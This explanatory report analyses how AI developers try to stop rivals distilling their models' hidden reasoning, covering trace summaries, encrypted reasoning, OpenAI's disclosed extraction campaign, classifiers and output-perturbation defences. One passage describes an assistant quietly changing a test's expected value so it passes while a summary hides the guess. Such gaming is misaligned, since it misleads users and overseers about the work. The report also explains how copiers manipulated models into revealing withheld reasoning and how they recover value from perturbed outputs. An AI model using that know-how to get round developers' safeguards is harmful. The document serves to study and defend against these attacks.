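| OpenAI, as reported by O’Shei | Coding and defensive security | Summaries | Light | Full traces better |
| Javaheri and colleagues | Mathematics | Summaries | Yes | Full traces better; summaries no better than RL alone |
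| Javaheri and colleagues | Mathematics | Traces rebuilt from summaries | Yes | About equal on harder problems |

The results are compatible. Full traces beat summaries in every comparison, with or without RL, except when the copier rebuilt the reasoning first. If the students in the two companies' tests learned from the summaries as they were, neither company has shown that its summaries would protect against a copier who rebuilds the reasoning.

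It is still hard to generalise from these mathematics problems to software. Claude's hidden traces in the main mathematics test had a median length of only 175 tokens, about as long as a short paragraph. One question asked in how many orders someone could eat three apples, two oranges and two bananas over a week. Claude's summary gave the formula, the calculation and the answer, 210, which left almost nothing to reconstruct. An agent that spends an hour on a bug may write thousands of words of reasoning, and a summary has to leave out most of them. For example, "Found the likely cause in the refresh function" omits which other causes Claude considered and why it rejected them.

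A coding session leaves more evidence of the model's reasoning than a mathematics answer does. The copier has the files Claude read, the commands it ran and its final edit, which rule out many false accounts of its reasoning. Similarly, Javaheri and colleagues expect their method to work on coding agents because agents produce many intermediate outputs, but they haven't tested it.

Research on shortening traces for legitimate reasons also suggests that a summary can preserve much of their value. *Compress-Distill* (2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open teachers and had other models compress them to between 9% and 21% of their original length. Students trained on the full traces were the most accurate at every size, but those trained on the compressed versions kept up to 96% of that accuracy. By the same measure, the student in Anthropic's experiment kept 89%.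 However, the compressed traces were meant to help students learn, while a developer's summary is meant to prevent that.

How much a student model loses also seems to depend on the subject. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that in mathematics, the more compression disrupted the structure of the reasoning, the further accuracy fell. On general tasks, heavy rewriting did no harm and sometimes helped, apparently by removing noise. Coding tasks could follow either pattern.

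Javaheri and colleagues conclude that any defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough to reconstruct approximate reasoning. Their evidence supports this fairly well for short mathematics problems, but in software engineering, both existing tests show that summaries make copying less effective. I expect a determined copier could close part of the 8.6-point gap by rebuilding traces and adding RL, but there isn't enough evidence yet to estimate how much.

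### What users lose

Showing only summaries affects every customer, including the great majority who will never train a model. O'Shei objects that users pay for the hidden tokens and need them to trace what an agent did in a complex task. He acknowledges that a model's reasoning is not always a reliable account of its behaviour, but it is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. If users can't see it, a faulty process runs for longer before anyone notices, and an agent may do something destructive that they could have stopped.

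Suppose an assistant can't get a test to pass, assumes the test is wrong and changes its expected value. The user could see from the full trace that the assistant was guessing, but might read in a summary only that it had updated an outdated test. They could still find the change in the edited file, but would have no warning that it needs a closer look. This matters most in long sessions, where few people read every edit.

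Customers also have to trust the developer's count of the tokens they can't see. Limited evidence suggests these counts are accurate. Javaheri and colleagues compared the lengths of hidden traces they had obtained from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini with the reported lengths, and more than 99% matched closely.

A developer could make summaries safer by making them vaguer, but that would also make them less useful to customers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof. A researcher may want the steps for their work and a copier may want them for training, and the developer can't remove them for the copier without also removing them for the researcher. Customers who find an assistant too secretive can also switch to a competitor.

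*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes a compromise in which a small extra model rewrites the full trace instead of briefly summarising it. The rewrite removes passages of self-talk and reorders the intermediate conclusions. People can still follow the argument, but student models of several sizes and types learned less from the rewritten version. However, the rewrite deliberately keeps the information in the trace, which a copier needs to reconstruct the original.

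### Keeping secrets out of view

Summaries would have some value even if they did nothing against distillation. A model may repeat sensitive material while it thinks, such as a password or access key that it memorised during training. Javaheri and colleagues cite evidence that summaries keep such details from users, which is partly why they still consider summaries worthwhile.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* warns that extracting a model's reasoning can also reveal information withheld from the final answer. For instance, a model might work out how to attack a program before refusing to explain the attack. Showing the full reasoning would then reveal the attack to the user, whether or not they wanted to train a model.

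## Can hidden reasoning be kept from being extracted and reused?

Summaries protect a reasoning trace only if copiers can't get the trace itself. Developers send the full trace to the customer's computer in encrypted form. Both researchers and copiers have found ways to recover hidden text from commercial models. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their controls in the second half of 2026, and each reports a steep fall in extraction. Their figures are self-reported and don't measure how good the copiers' own models have become.

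### Why the reasoning leaves the server

A language model retains no information between requests, so in the session that repaired auth.ts, the harness resent the whole conversation at each turn. The model also needed its earlier reasoning; otherwise it would have had to work out again why the three tests were failing before editing the file.

The developer could store the reasoning on its own servers, but it would have to keep data for every open conversation, including those of customers who have asked it to retain nothing. It is simpler to give the reasoning to the customer's program and get it back with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help article for programmers, calls each piece of reasoning a thinking block. The program sends these blocks back with the system prompt, the tool definitions and the earlier messages.

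Encryption prevents the customer from reading a block of hidden reasoning, and a signature shows that nobody has altered it, but neither restricts where the customer can use it. The server has the key, so it can decrypt any genuine block it receives and pass the text to a model, which then replies to whoever sent the request. Keeping the reasoning secret therefore depends on the model not repeating it, however strong the encryption is.

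### The campaign OpenAI disclosed

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a coordinated campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It said the operators had manipulated the models into revealing the reasoning, but "did not break our encryption" or gain access to stored conversations.

OpenAI first saw a low level of activity on 1 July. The activity grew gradually until 24 and 25 July, when about 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the same pattern. By 28 July, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the operation that day.

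The 4,000 users sent an average of only four matching prompts each over the two days. A usage limit strict enough to stop them would have been intolerable for ordinary customers, so OpenAI had to recognise the pattern across accounts. Such a campaign can also grow quickly, as the number of suspicious users almost quadrupled in about three days. These figures don't measure how much reasoning the operators obtained.

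OpenAI was less sure who was responsible. It said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. OpenAI published no technical evidence for the accusation and told Johnson that it was withholding further details for security reasons (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). Anthropic and the US agencies have also accused Moonshot of extracting reasoning, which makes the claim more plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

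In response, OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up and infrastructure controls, and expanded its network monitoring. It also fixed the flaw, so encrypted reasoning from one conversation no longer works in another. According to Johnson, outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI in August. If it was the same flaw, OpenAI stopped the campaign's accounts before fixing it.

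OpenAI said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability. The researchers who tested rebuilt reasoning traces had obtained real traces from both Claude and GPT models, which supports that claim. OpenAI also shared information about the incident with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum.

### Screening the requests

Anthropic's first control is a two-stage classifier that screens for requests intended to extract reasoning. In a typical two-stage design, a first stage that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more thorough second stage. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first stage flags 2% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirms 5% of those. Together they would block only 0.1% of legitimate requests, and the slower stage would check only a small part of the traffic. But an extraction attempt escapes if either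 stage misses it. If the first stage catches 99% of attempts and the second catches 95% of those, about 6% get through.

When the classifier blocks a request, the customer receives a normal response marked as a refusal, with a category that gives the reason. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* defines the reasoning extraction category as requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its reply. Another category covers requests that could help someone develop a competing AI model. These classifiers run on the Claude Fable models, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

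OpenAI also screens its models' output. According to O'Shei, its classifiers examine the arguments of tool calls (the inputs a model gives to a tool) before they reach the customer. Most of a coding assistant's output consists of tool calls, so a developer that checked only the written replies would leave most of it unexamined.

### Tying reasoning to its conversation

Anthropic's second control, preserved thinking, checks that a block of reasoning is sent back in the same context that produced it. The server compares the system prompt, the tool definitions and every earlier message with the originals. One standard way to do this is to compute a hash of everything that came before the reasoning, store it inside the encrypted block, and compute it again when the block returns. If anything has changed, the two hashes will differ.

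Anthropic introduced the check because altering earlier parts of a conversation is a common technique in distillation campaigns. But honest programs alter them too. In the auth.ts session, a harness might shorten the test report from turn 1 after the third turn to save space. The change would have these effects:

| Reasoning from | What came before it | Still usable? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | System prompt, tools and the user's request | Yes |
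| Turn 2 | All of that, plus turn 1 and its test report | No |
| Turn 3 | All of that, plus turn 2 and the contents of two files | No |

A single edit therefore invalidates all the reasoning after it. By default, Anthropic's server rejects the request with an error. Programmers can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, and Claude then answers without them. OpenAI's server removes them automatically.

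A third control limits which models can read the reasoning. If a weaker model could read a stronger model's reasoning, that reasoning would be only as safe as the weaker model's safeguards. Anthropic therefore lets models read reasoning from weaker models but not from stronger ones. For example, Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from Opus 5.5, but not the reverse. When a program switches to a model that can't read a block of reasoning, the server ignores the block without returning an error. The block becomes usable again if the program switches back.

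Anthropic also ties the reasoning from some models to the account that produced it. An account here means an organisation on Anthropic's own platform, an Amazon Web Services account on Amazon Bedrock, and a Google Cloud project on the version of Claude that Google manages. Linked accounts, such as those under the same parent organisation, can share the reasoning. The restriction makes it harder for banned copiers to continue saved sessions on a new account. It also protects customers who accidentally publish a session, because a stranger can't use the encrypted reasoning in it.

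### Which models and accounts are covered

Anthropic started the context check with new accounts, where it sees the highest concentration of abuse linked to distillation. Anthropic's current rules are stricter for its newest models:

| Claude models | Accounts subject to the context check | Reasoning tied to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Created on or after 31 August 2026 | Yes |
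| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Created on or after 31 August 2026 | No |
| Mythos 5.1 | None | No |
| Fable 5, Opus 5 and older models | None | No |

The entry for Mythos 5.1 comes from Anthropic's *Migration guide*, which exempts that model from the check, although it applies the limits on reading between models. The rules cover Claude on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. This closes a gap, since copiers often reach the models through cloud companies.

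A copier can also avoid the context check on every model except the two newest by using an account opened before 31 August or a key stolen from an older customer. Anthropic presumably exempted older accounts to avoid breaking its customers' programs, but stolen keys usually belong to those accounts.

The second gap is that every Claude model can read reasoning from older models (Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and their predecessors), according to Anthropic's developer documentation. Anthropic's own test on SWE-bench Verified showed that Opus 4.8's traces are still valuable, and a company trying to catch up may not need the newest model's reasoning. The gap should matter less as newer models pull ahead, or once Anthropic retires the old ones.

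The table also slightly understates the protection against moving reasoning between accounts. Anthropic can discard reasoning produced by an account that is no longer in good standing, even when the model lacks account binding. This applies to requests sent to any Fable or Mythos model, and to Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

### How many blocks are mistakes?

As with account bans, a classifier with a low false-positive rate can still block many legitimate requests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant receives one million requests, 100 of which are attempts to extract its reasoning. If the classifier catches all 100 and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also blocks about 1,000 of the 999,900 legitimate requests. Only about 9% of the roughly 1,100 blocks are correct.

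The result depends heavily on how common extraction is. If 10,000 of the million requests were extraction attempts, the same classifier would wrongly block 990 legitimate requests, and about 91% of its blocks would be correct. New accounts are more likely than old ones to belong to copiers, so blocks on them are more likely to be correct. For the same reason, a single block is weak evidence for banning a long-standing customer.

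Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. The article gives no denominator, but 许 describes the figure as a share of legitimate requests, as in the example. It would be a far stronger claim as a share of blocked requests, because fewer than one block in a thousand would then be a mistake.

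"Below 0.1%" also covers a wide range. At a true rate of 0.001%, the classifier in the first example would make only 10 mistakes, and 91% of its blocks would be correct. Outsiders can't calculate how often a block is justified unless Anthropic publishes the actual rate and the share of traffic that consists of extraction attempts.

Coding agents make many requests per task, so even a low rate of false blocks can affect many sessions. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of a false block, a session of 40 requests would have a 3.9% chance of at least one. The errors are probably not independent, though, because the wording that triggers the classifier is often in a system prompt or tool description, which the harness sends with every request. Most programmers would then never see a false block, while a few would see one on almost every request until they found the wording responsible.

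### The claimed 90 to 99% reduction

Anthropic measured the reduction of 90 to 99% itself, from its own traffic, and published it on 12 October 2026.

A short description attached to Anthropic's post says the company has reduced "the rate of distillation" by more than 90%, but it seems to have measured something narrower. The Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle quotes Anthropic saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". A tenfold drop is 90% and a hundredfold drop is 99%, so the percentages almost certainly come from this measurement.

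The amount left over varies tenfold, from 1% to 10%, so the range is wider than it looks. If copiers had been extracting 10 billion reasoning tokens, at 5,000 tokens per coding session (invented numbers), they would still get 100 million to 1 billion, enough for 20,000 to 200,000 sessions. The *SWE-Lego* student model learned from only 18,000 trajectories, so the remainder could still be useful, especially to a copier who chose the tasks carefully.

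Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. If some copiers switched to a method that its systems don't detect, the measured amount would fall while they kept collecting reasoning. The company has reason to look hard for such methods, but the measurement can't rule them out. The figure also predates Fable 5.2 and its context check on all accounts, so the controls may now be stronger.

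Anthropic admits that no highly sophisticated, persistent attempt has yet tested the controls. It also considers them about as robust as the system that stops Claude from helping people make biological weapons, according to 杨. That is encouraging, since Anthropic has strong reasons to make that system work, but it is only an estimate of how hard the controls should be to defeat. Nobody yet knows how well they hold up against a capable copier who keeps trying for months, and the campaigns of 2026 suggest that such copiers exist.

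### What OpenAI's tests add

OpenAI measured its progress by attacking its own models. The tests used six attacking models, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written summary of OpenAI's November report. O'Shei gives the same figures for the first of the two tests in the table.

| Developer | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Success in extracting reasoning from earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% |
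| OpenAI | Success in extracting reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |
| Anthropic | Reasoning tokens that distillers extracted from Claude | Not given | 1 to 10% of the earlier amount |

The first OpenAI result compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. The improvement is larger for reasoning from earlier requests, which is protected by binding it to a conversation. Reasoning from the current request hasn't left the server yet, so OpenAI has to protect it by training the model to refuse and by using classifiers.

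If the test rates held for real campaigns, a copier who wanted 100,000 reasoning traces from earlier requests would need about 185,000 attempts against the old model and 50 million against the new one. Getting as many traces from current requests would take about 11 million attempts against the new model. Alibaba sent more than 151 million exchanges to Claude between May and July, so 11 million attempts is possible in volume. But OpenAI would have millions of chances to notice, and DoNews reports that it already bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation.

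This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An average of 0.9% could also mean that nearly all attacks always fail and a rare one usually works. A copier who found that attack would need far fewer attempts, at least until OpenAI noticed. The tests are therefore good evidence that extraction has become harder for most attackers, but weaker evidence that it has become harder for the best ones.

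### What extraction figures leave out

Neither company's figures cover the rest of a coding session, which a copier can still record. The figures also exclude requests to write programming tasks or grade another model's answers.

Each company's figures also cover only its own service, but the NSA, CISA and FBI say copiers use several providers and try to take the best capabilities of each model. If Anthropic's controls pushed a copier towards another developer's model, Anthropic would record a success, but the copier might lose very little. Copiers also still have the reasoning they collected before the controls existed.

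The largest omission is the quality of the copied models. Cutting extracted reasoning by 99% doesn't necessarily make a rival's model any worse. If the mathematics results of Javaheri and colleagues also held for coding agents, a copier with no access to the exact reasoning could still get much of its benefit by rebuilding it from summaries.

Javaheri and colleagues suggest that developers might do better with defences that examine a batch of requests together. A single summary reveals little, and a copier needs thousands. Anthropic's context check and classifier examine one request or conversation at a time, so they depend on account-level detection to find copiers whose individual requests break no rules.

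### What the controls cost programmers

People who use Claude Code or Anthropic's other apps don't have to change anything, because those programs already handle the reasoning correctly. Programmers who build their own tools on Claude, including the makers of competing harnesses, have to handle it themselves.

The most common problem is probably compaction, in which a harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary so that the conversation still fits in the model's input. Doing this on the customer's computer changes the earlier messages and invalidates the reasoning that follows. Inserting reminders into earlier messages or changing the tools partway through a session can have the same effect. Anthropic offers replacements that run on its servers, although those for compaction and mid-session tool changes were still in beta when it published its guidance. Anthropic's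 *Context editing* describes another, which trims the conversation after it reaches the server. This leaves the customer's copy unchanged and the reasoning valid.

These replacements work, but they make a harness more dependent on Anthropic. A company that wrote its own compaction to work with several developers' models must now either write a separate version for Claude or accept that Claude will lose some of its reasoning.

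Encrypting the reasoning also makes sensitive data harder to remove. If a password turns up in a test log and a programmer deletes it from the saved conversation, Anthropic advises also removing every later block of reasoning, because Claude may have repeated the password there and the programmer can't read the encrypted blocks to check. Once they are removed, Claude has to continue without that reasoning.

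Lost reasoning can cost the customer money, because Claude may have to redo it and Anthropic bills reasoning as output even when the customer never sees it. As an invented example, suppose Claude wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning in each of nine turns, and an edit near the start made nearly all of it unusable. If Claude had to redo a third of the work at the tenth turn, the customer would pay for about 6,000 extra output tokens and wait while Claude wrote them. The customer would save a little on input, since Anthropic doesn't charge for dropped blocks. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can significantly increase the number of output tokens, and recommends it only as a temporary measure.

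The check also benefits customers. When a conversation only grows at the end, the server can reuse its processed copy of the beginning, which makes requests cheaper and faster. Some harnesses may therefore cost less to run once their makers have adapted them to the check.

False blocks from the classifier often happen because programmers have long asked models to write out their thinking before answering, which used to improve the answers. A tool might have a "reasoning" field that the model fills in before it names a file to edit, or a prompt might ask for a running log of the model's thoughts. Anthropic lists both among the common causes of refusals. It suggests asking instead for a short explanation or a list of the actions taken, or using the official summaries. For some other kinds of refusal, Anthropic can automatically send the request to a different model, but it recommends no substitute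 for reasoning extraction refusals, so the programmer has to find and change the wording.

Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for such a refusal. In June, requests refused before any output were free. Anthropic now charges the normal price for them if the reason is reasoning extraction, help with developing a competing model, or biological harm, but not if it is computer security. If Claude has already begun to answer, the customer pays for the input and the partial output, whatever the category. Anthropic says the new charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it applies only to categories with few false positives.

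The charge is negligible for an average honest customer, but a copier whose attempts succeed 1% of the time would pay for 100 requests to get one trace. The charge therefore falls mainly on copiers, unless they use stolen cards or someone else's key and the victim pays. It is least fair to a small company whose tool happens to contain wording that gets its requests blocked. The company's agent might retry a blocked request automatically, and every retry would add to the bill and count towards the usage limit without returning any code.

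## Can answers be altered so that a model trained on them learns less?

A developer can also leave its outputs available to copiers but alter them so that a model trained on them learns less. In the best-known test, on school mathematics, the copying model's accuracy fell by about 40%, while the original model's fell by about 20%. Later experiments found a smaller gap, because a copier can clean the data, ask more questions or give more weight to the most useful answers. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and small models, and none of the main experiments described below included code.

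### How antidistillation sampling works

Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, which favours tokens that would make a student model trained on them perform worse, as long as the teacher model also gives those tokens a fairly high probability.

The method needs a measure of harm. Suppose a student trains for one small step on a single token from the teacher. Its loss on a set of test problems, written ℓ, will rise or fall slightly, and the token's harm score is the change:

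Δ = ℓ(student after the step) − ℓ(student before the step)

A positive score means that the token makes the student worse. The developer doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it calculates the scores using a small model of its own, called a proxy student, and hopes that tokens that harm the proxy will also harm other students.

Calculating Δ directly would take a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary, each time the model writes a word. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For very small steps, training on a token raises the test loss to the same degree that worsening the student raises the token's probability. The developer can therefore worsen the student once, in advance, and see which tokens become more likely:

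1. Before it serves any requests, the developer works out which small change to the proxy's weights would raise its test loss fastest. It saves a second copy of the proxy with that change, scaled by a small number ε.
2. For each new token, both copies of the proxy calculate a probability for every candidate.
3. A candidate's harm score is the natural logarithm of its probability in the worsened copy, minus the logarithm in the original copy, divided by ε.
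4. The software adjusts the teacher's probabilities with these scores and picks a token.

Savani and colleagues set ε to 0.0001. A token whose probability rises from 10% in the original proxy to 10.001% in the worsened one then has a score of 1.

The adjustment in the last step follows this rule, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and τ is the temperature:

new probability ∝ p^(1/τ) × e^(λΔ)

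The sign ∝ means the software rescales the results to add up to one. The strength parameter λ sets how much the harm scores count, and at λ = 0 the rule gives ordinary sampling.

Suppose the teacher gives 60% to one token and 40% to another, with harm scores of 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5 and a temperature of 1, the first token keeps its weight of 0.6, and the second token's weight rises to 0.4 × e^0.5, or about 0.66. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 48% and 52%, so the second token is now slightly more likely than the first. The user loses nothing if both tokens continue the text equally well, but if the first is a minus sign in a correct formula and the second is a bracket that breaks it, the user is now more likely to get a bug.

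### The original trade-off

Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion parameters, a Qwen model with 3 billion as the proxy, and a Llama model of similar size as the student. Because the proxy and student came from different families, the test also showed that the harm could carry over to a model the developer had not prepared for.

"Antidistillation Sampling" compares its method with raising the temperature, which also makes the teacher's text less reliable. Raising the temperature pushed the student below its accuracy before distillation only once the teacher's own accuracy had dropped to 20%. Antidistillation sampling did so while the teacher still answered 70% of the questions correctly.

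Libon and colleagues report that the student loses about 40% when the teacher loses about 20%. The teacher's accuracy falls from roughly 90% to 70%, so customers would see about three times as many wrong answers. No company could sell a coding assistant with that many more errors.

Accuracy also understates the damage to customers, who have to read the reasoning as well as the answer. Even a correct answer can come with bizarre reasoning, and a student trained on it learns some nonsense. One problem asked how much a painter would earn from selling twice as many pictures as the month before. When the teacher's accuracy was about 71%, its output began with the word "fiber" repeated and an apology for not being designed to help with sales calculations, followed by a correct solution.

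### A threat model with three parts

Savani and colleagues tested a very simple copier, who asks each question once and trains on the answer. Libon and colleagues report that almost all later papers on output perturbation tested the same kind of copier, including the benchmark DistillGuard, which covers paraphrased and poisoned answers. They argue that a claim about such a defence means little without a description of what the copier can do. They add an interface profile, P, to the query budget, Q, and the number of distinct prompts, D. The profile describes what the copier can send, what the developer does to the answer before returning it, and what the copier receives.

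Separating Q from D matters because good prompts are expensive to write, while reusing one costs only the price of another request. If Q is larger than D, a copier can resend prompts that got poor answers the first time. P covers features such as token probabilities, choice of temperature and summaries in place of full reasoning. Work on the copier's own machines counts as free.

Libon and colleagues then repeated the original experiment on GSM8K with the same teacher, proxy and student. They fixed D at 5,231 prompts and tried five values of λ, from 0.0553 to 0.107. The teacher kept at least 70% accuracy at all five values.

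### What a slightly better copier recovers

The first test kept Q equal to D, as in the original work, but let the copier clean up the answers before training. The altered answers often got stuck repeating meaningless words, and deleting the repetition recovered much of the lost accuracy. Training on the uncleaned answers had left the student less accurate than before distillation at the higher values of λ, which suggested that the data was worthless. After the cleanup, the student was more accurate than before distillation at every value of λ.

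A more thorough clean-up used another language model to mark the words that did not belong. The student then lost about as much accuracy as the teacher did, so the defence no longer hurt the copier more than the customer. Discarding traces with wrong answers helped only a little, because many of the spoiled traces still ended in the right answer.

The second test used the same clean-up but raised Q from D to as much as 4D. Student accuracy rose steadily with the number of requests. For the three weakest perturbations, a Q of at least 2D recovered almost all the lost accuracy, so the defence roughly doubled the number of requests a copier needed. This does hinder copying, and it would combine well with strict usage limits, but the campaigns of 2026 suggest that serious copiers can make the extra requests.

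The more a developer perturbs its outputs, the more requests it has to allow, because an honest customer who gets a wrong answer will ask again. Libon and colleagues estimated how many requests an honest user would need to get a correct answer to each question, and allowed the copier the same number. At the higher values of λ, this was enough for a near-complete recovery, though they interpolated this result from their other measurements and did not test it directly.

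The third test changed P by using prefill, a feature that lets the caller supply the beginning of the model's answer. Fixing a single opening token raised student accuracy by about 5 percentage points at every query budget. With enough requests, the student recovered almost fully across the full range of λ.

A fixed opening makes the teacher more certain about what follows, so the perturbation changes fewer tokens. If the teacher gives one token a 99% probability and another 1%, a small adjustment won't change which ranks first, but at 52% and 48% it easily can. Developers can prevent this by removing prefill, as Anthropic has done for its Claude models since Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek still offered prefill when Libon and colleagues wrote.

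The study used one small student and one set of easy problems, and did not include a search for the best possible attack. At values of λ well above 0.107, extra requests added little to the recovery, but the teacher also got so many questions wrong that the defence would have been useless in practice.

### The effect of further training

Javaheri and colleagues tested the same defence with RL added after distillation, as in their work on summaries. Their low, mild and high perturbations cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. The table gives the student's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

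| Perturbation | Qwen2.5-0.5B before RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B after RL | Llama-3.2-3B before RL | Llama-3.2-3B after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High | 13.1% | 34.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| RL without distillation | | 40.3% | | 24.3% |

For the Qwen student, the effect of low and mild perturbation disappeared after RL, which Javaheri and colleagues present as their main result on the method. But the same student reached 40.3% with RL alone, only 0.3 points less than with distillation from the unaltered teacher followed by RL. Distillation added so little that it would be hard to detect whether a defence had removed the benefit.

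The Llama student is the more informative case because distillation did help it, with unaltered answers adding 3.6 points over RL alone. With low perturbation, the student finished 2 points below RL alone, so the copier would have done better without the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can work in some cases, but suggest that the student may simply have had a worse teacher. They also found that perturbation weaker than the low setting had no noticeable effect even before RL, and they doubt that a company would accept a 10% loss in quality.

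The copier in this experiment did not clean the data or send extra requests. Nobody appears to have tested data cleaning, repeated requests and RL together, though a well-funded copier would probably use all three.

### Distillation as a game

Allouah and colleagues approached the problem from theory. They treat distillation as a game in which the developer moves first and the copier responds. Each possible answer y to a prompt x has a value v(x, y), which is high if training on it would help the student. The developer wants the average value of its outputs to be low even after the copier has made the best use of them. The outcome of the game is

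min over altered teachers, max over copier's weightings, of the average of v(x, y)

Both sides need limits, because otherwise the developer could simply return nonsense and the copier could imagine any data it liked. The developer must therefore keep the altered teacher close to the original, and the copier can only choose how much weight to give the answers it has received.

Allouah and colleagues prove that each side's best response takes a simple form:

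copier's weight ∝ (frequency in the data) × e^(ηv)

altered teacher's probability ∝ (original probability) × e^(−λv)

Here η measures how selective the copier is. At η = 0.5, an answer whose value is 2 units higher than another's gets e^1, or about 2.7, times the weight in training. The teacher's rule instead favours lower-value answers. If v is the harm score with its sign reversed, antidistillation sampling approximates this rule, so the theory explains the method's form.

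The student applies the copier's rule by estimating each answer's value during training. It checks whether learning from the answer would also reduce its loss on a separate set of problems. It sends no extra requests and doesn't rewrite any answers. A real copier could do this and more, so Allouah and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit on how much a copier could learn from the answers.

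### Mixing in a weaker model

The same theory led them to a cheaper defence, called Product-of-Experts. It treats an answer as valuable if the teacher considers it much more likely than a proxy student does, because the student then presumably has something to learn from it. Putting this measure into the teacher's rule gives

new probability ∝ p_teacher^(1−γ) × p_proxy^γ

The parameter γ sets the weight of the weaker proxy model in the mixture. In an invented example, the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, while the proxy gives them 20% and 80%. At γ = 0.65, the setting in the main GSM8K test, the mixture gives them about 32% and 68%. The method needs one pass through the proxy per token, while antidistillation sampling needs two.

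Allouah and colleagues compared the defences at similar levels of teacher accuracy, using the same three models as Savani and colleagues.

| Test and defence | Teacher | Ordinary student | Student that reweights | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
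| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K by about 5 points and an ordinary student's by 23. When the student reweighted its data, both lost about 5 points. Product-of-Experts did slightly better, lowering the teacher's accuracy by about 6 points and the student's by 7. Even a drop in accuracy from 87% to 82% gives customers about 40% more wrong answers.

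Throwing out damaged traces was much less effective than reweighting. It raised the ordinary student's accuracy by about 3 points under antidistillation sampling and 5 under Product-of-Experts, and left it more than 12 points behind the student that reweighted. The clean-up by Libon and colleagues succeeded, but it deleted only the bad passages and kept the rest of the trace, whereas this filter discarded the whole trace.

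Product-of-Experts also produced more readable reasoning than antidistillation sampling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the traces by whether a person could identify and check each step, and more of those from Product-of-Experts got high marks. Its grades agreed well with a human's on a sample of 30.

The choice of proxy also matters. When the researchers replaced the proxy with one half the size and left λ unchanged, antidistillation sampling cut the teacher's accuracy to 21%, while the teacher using Product-of-Experts still scored 78%. They had to roughly halve λ to bring accuracy with antidistillation sampling back above 80%. A developer that updates its models every few months would have to repeat this tuning each time.

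Product-of-Experts suppresses the outputs on which a strong model differs most from a weak one, which are the outputs that customers of a leading coding assistant pay for. Mixing in a small model does limited damage on school mathematics, where the small model can get many of the steps right, but it might do much more on a difficult bug in a large repository.

### Rewriting the reasoning

The methods described so far change the teacher's text as it is generated. A developer can instead let the teacher finish, then have a second model rewrite the reasoning but not the final answer. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of doing this. In the most successful one, a language model repeatedly proposed instructions for the rewriter, and the researchers scored each instruction by how much it reduced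 the performance of a group of proxy student models. Methods that calculated the changes mathematically, token by token, were less effective.

The reported results are far better than those of any other defence in this field. Student accuracy fell by as much as 61%, to below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, while the teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. The teacher improved because a much larger rewriter (120 billion parameters, against the teacher's 7 billion) corrected its mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to correct it, so it should not expect the same improvement.

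Allouah and colleagues found a more serious problem in the rewritten GSM8K data that the project published. The median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2, and 72% of traces had five words or fewer. The rewriting had mostly removed the reasoning in this data, although Ma and colleagues describe it as preserving the reasoning's meaning.

Rewriting the answers seems to have worked mainly by hiding the reasoning. A Llama student model trained on the rewritten data scored 8.6% on GSM8K, down from 57.7%. In a separate experiment by Allouah and colleagues, the same model scored 3.4% after training on questions and bare answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on the output of commercial models. A developer can hide the reasoning more simply, but customers would lose just as much.

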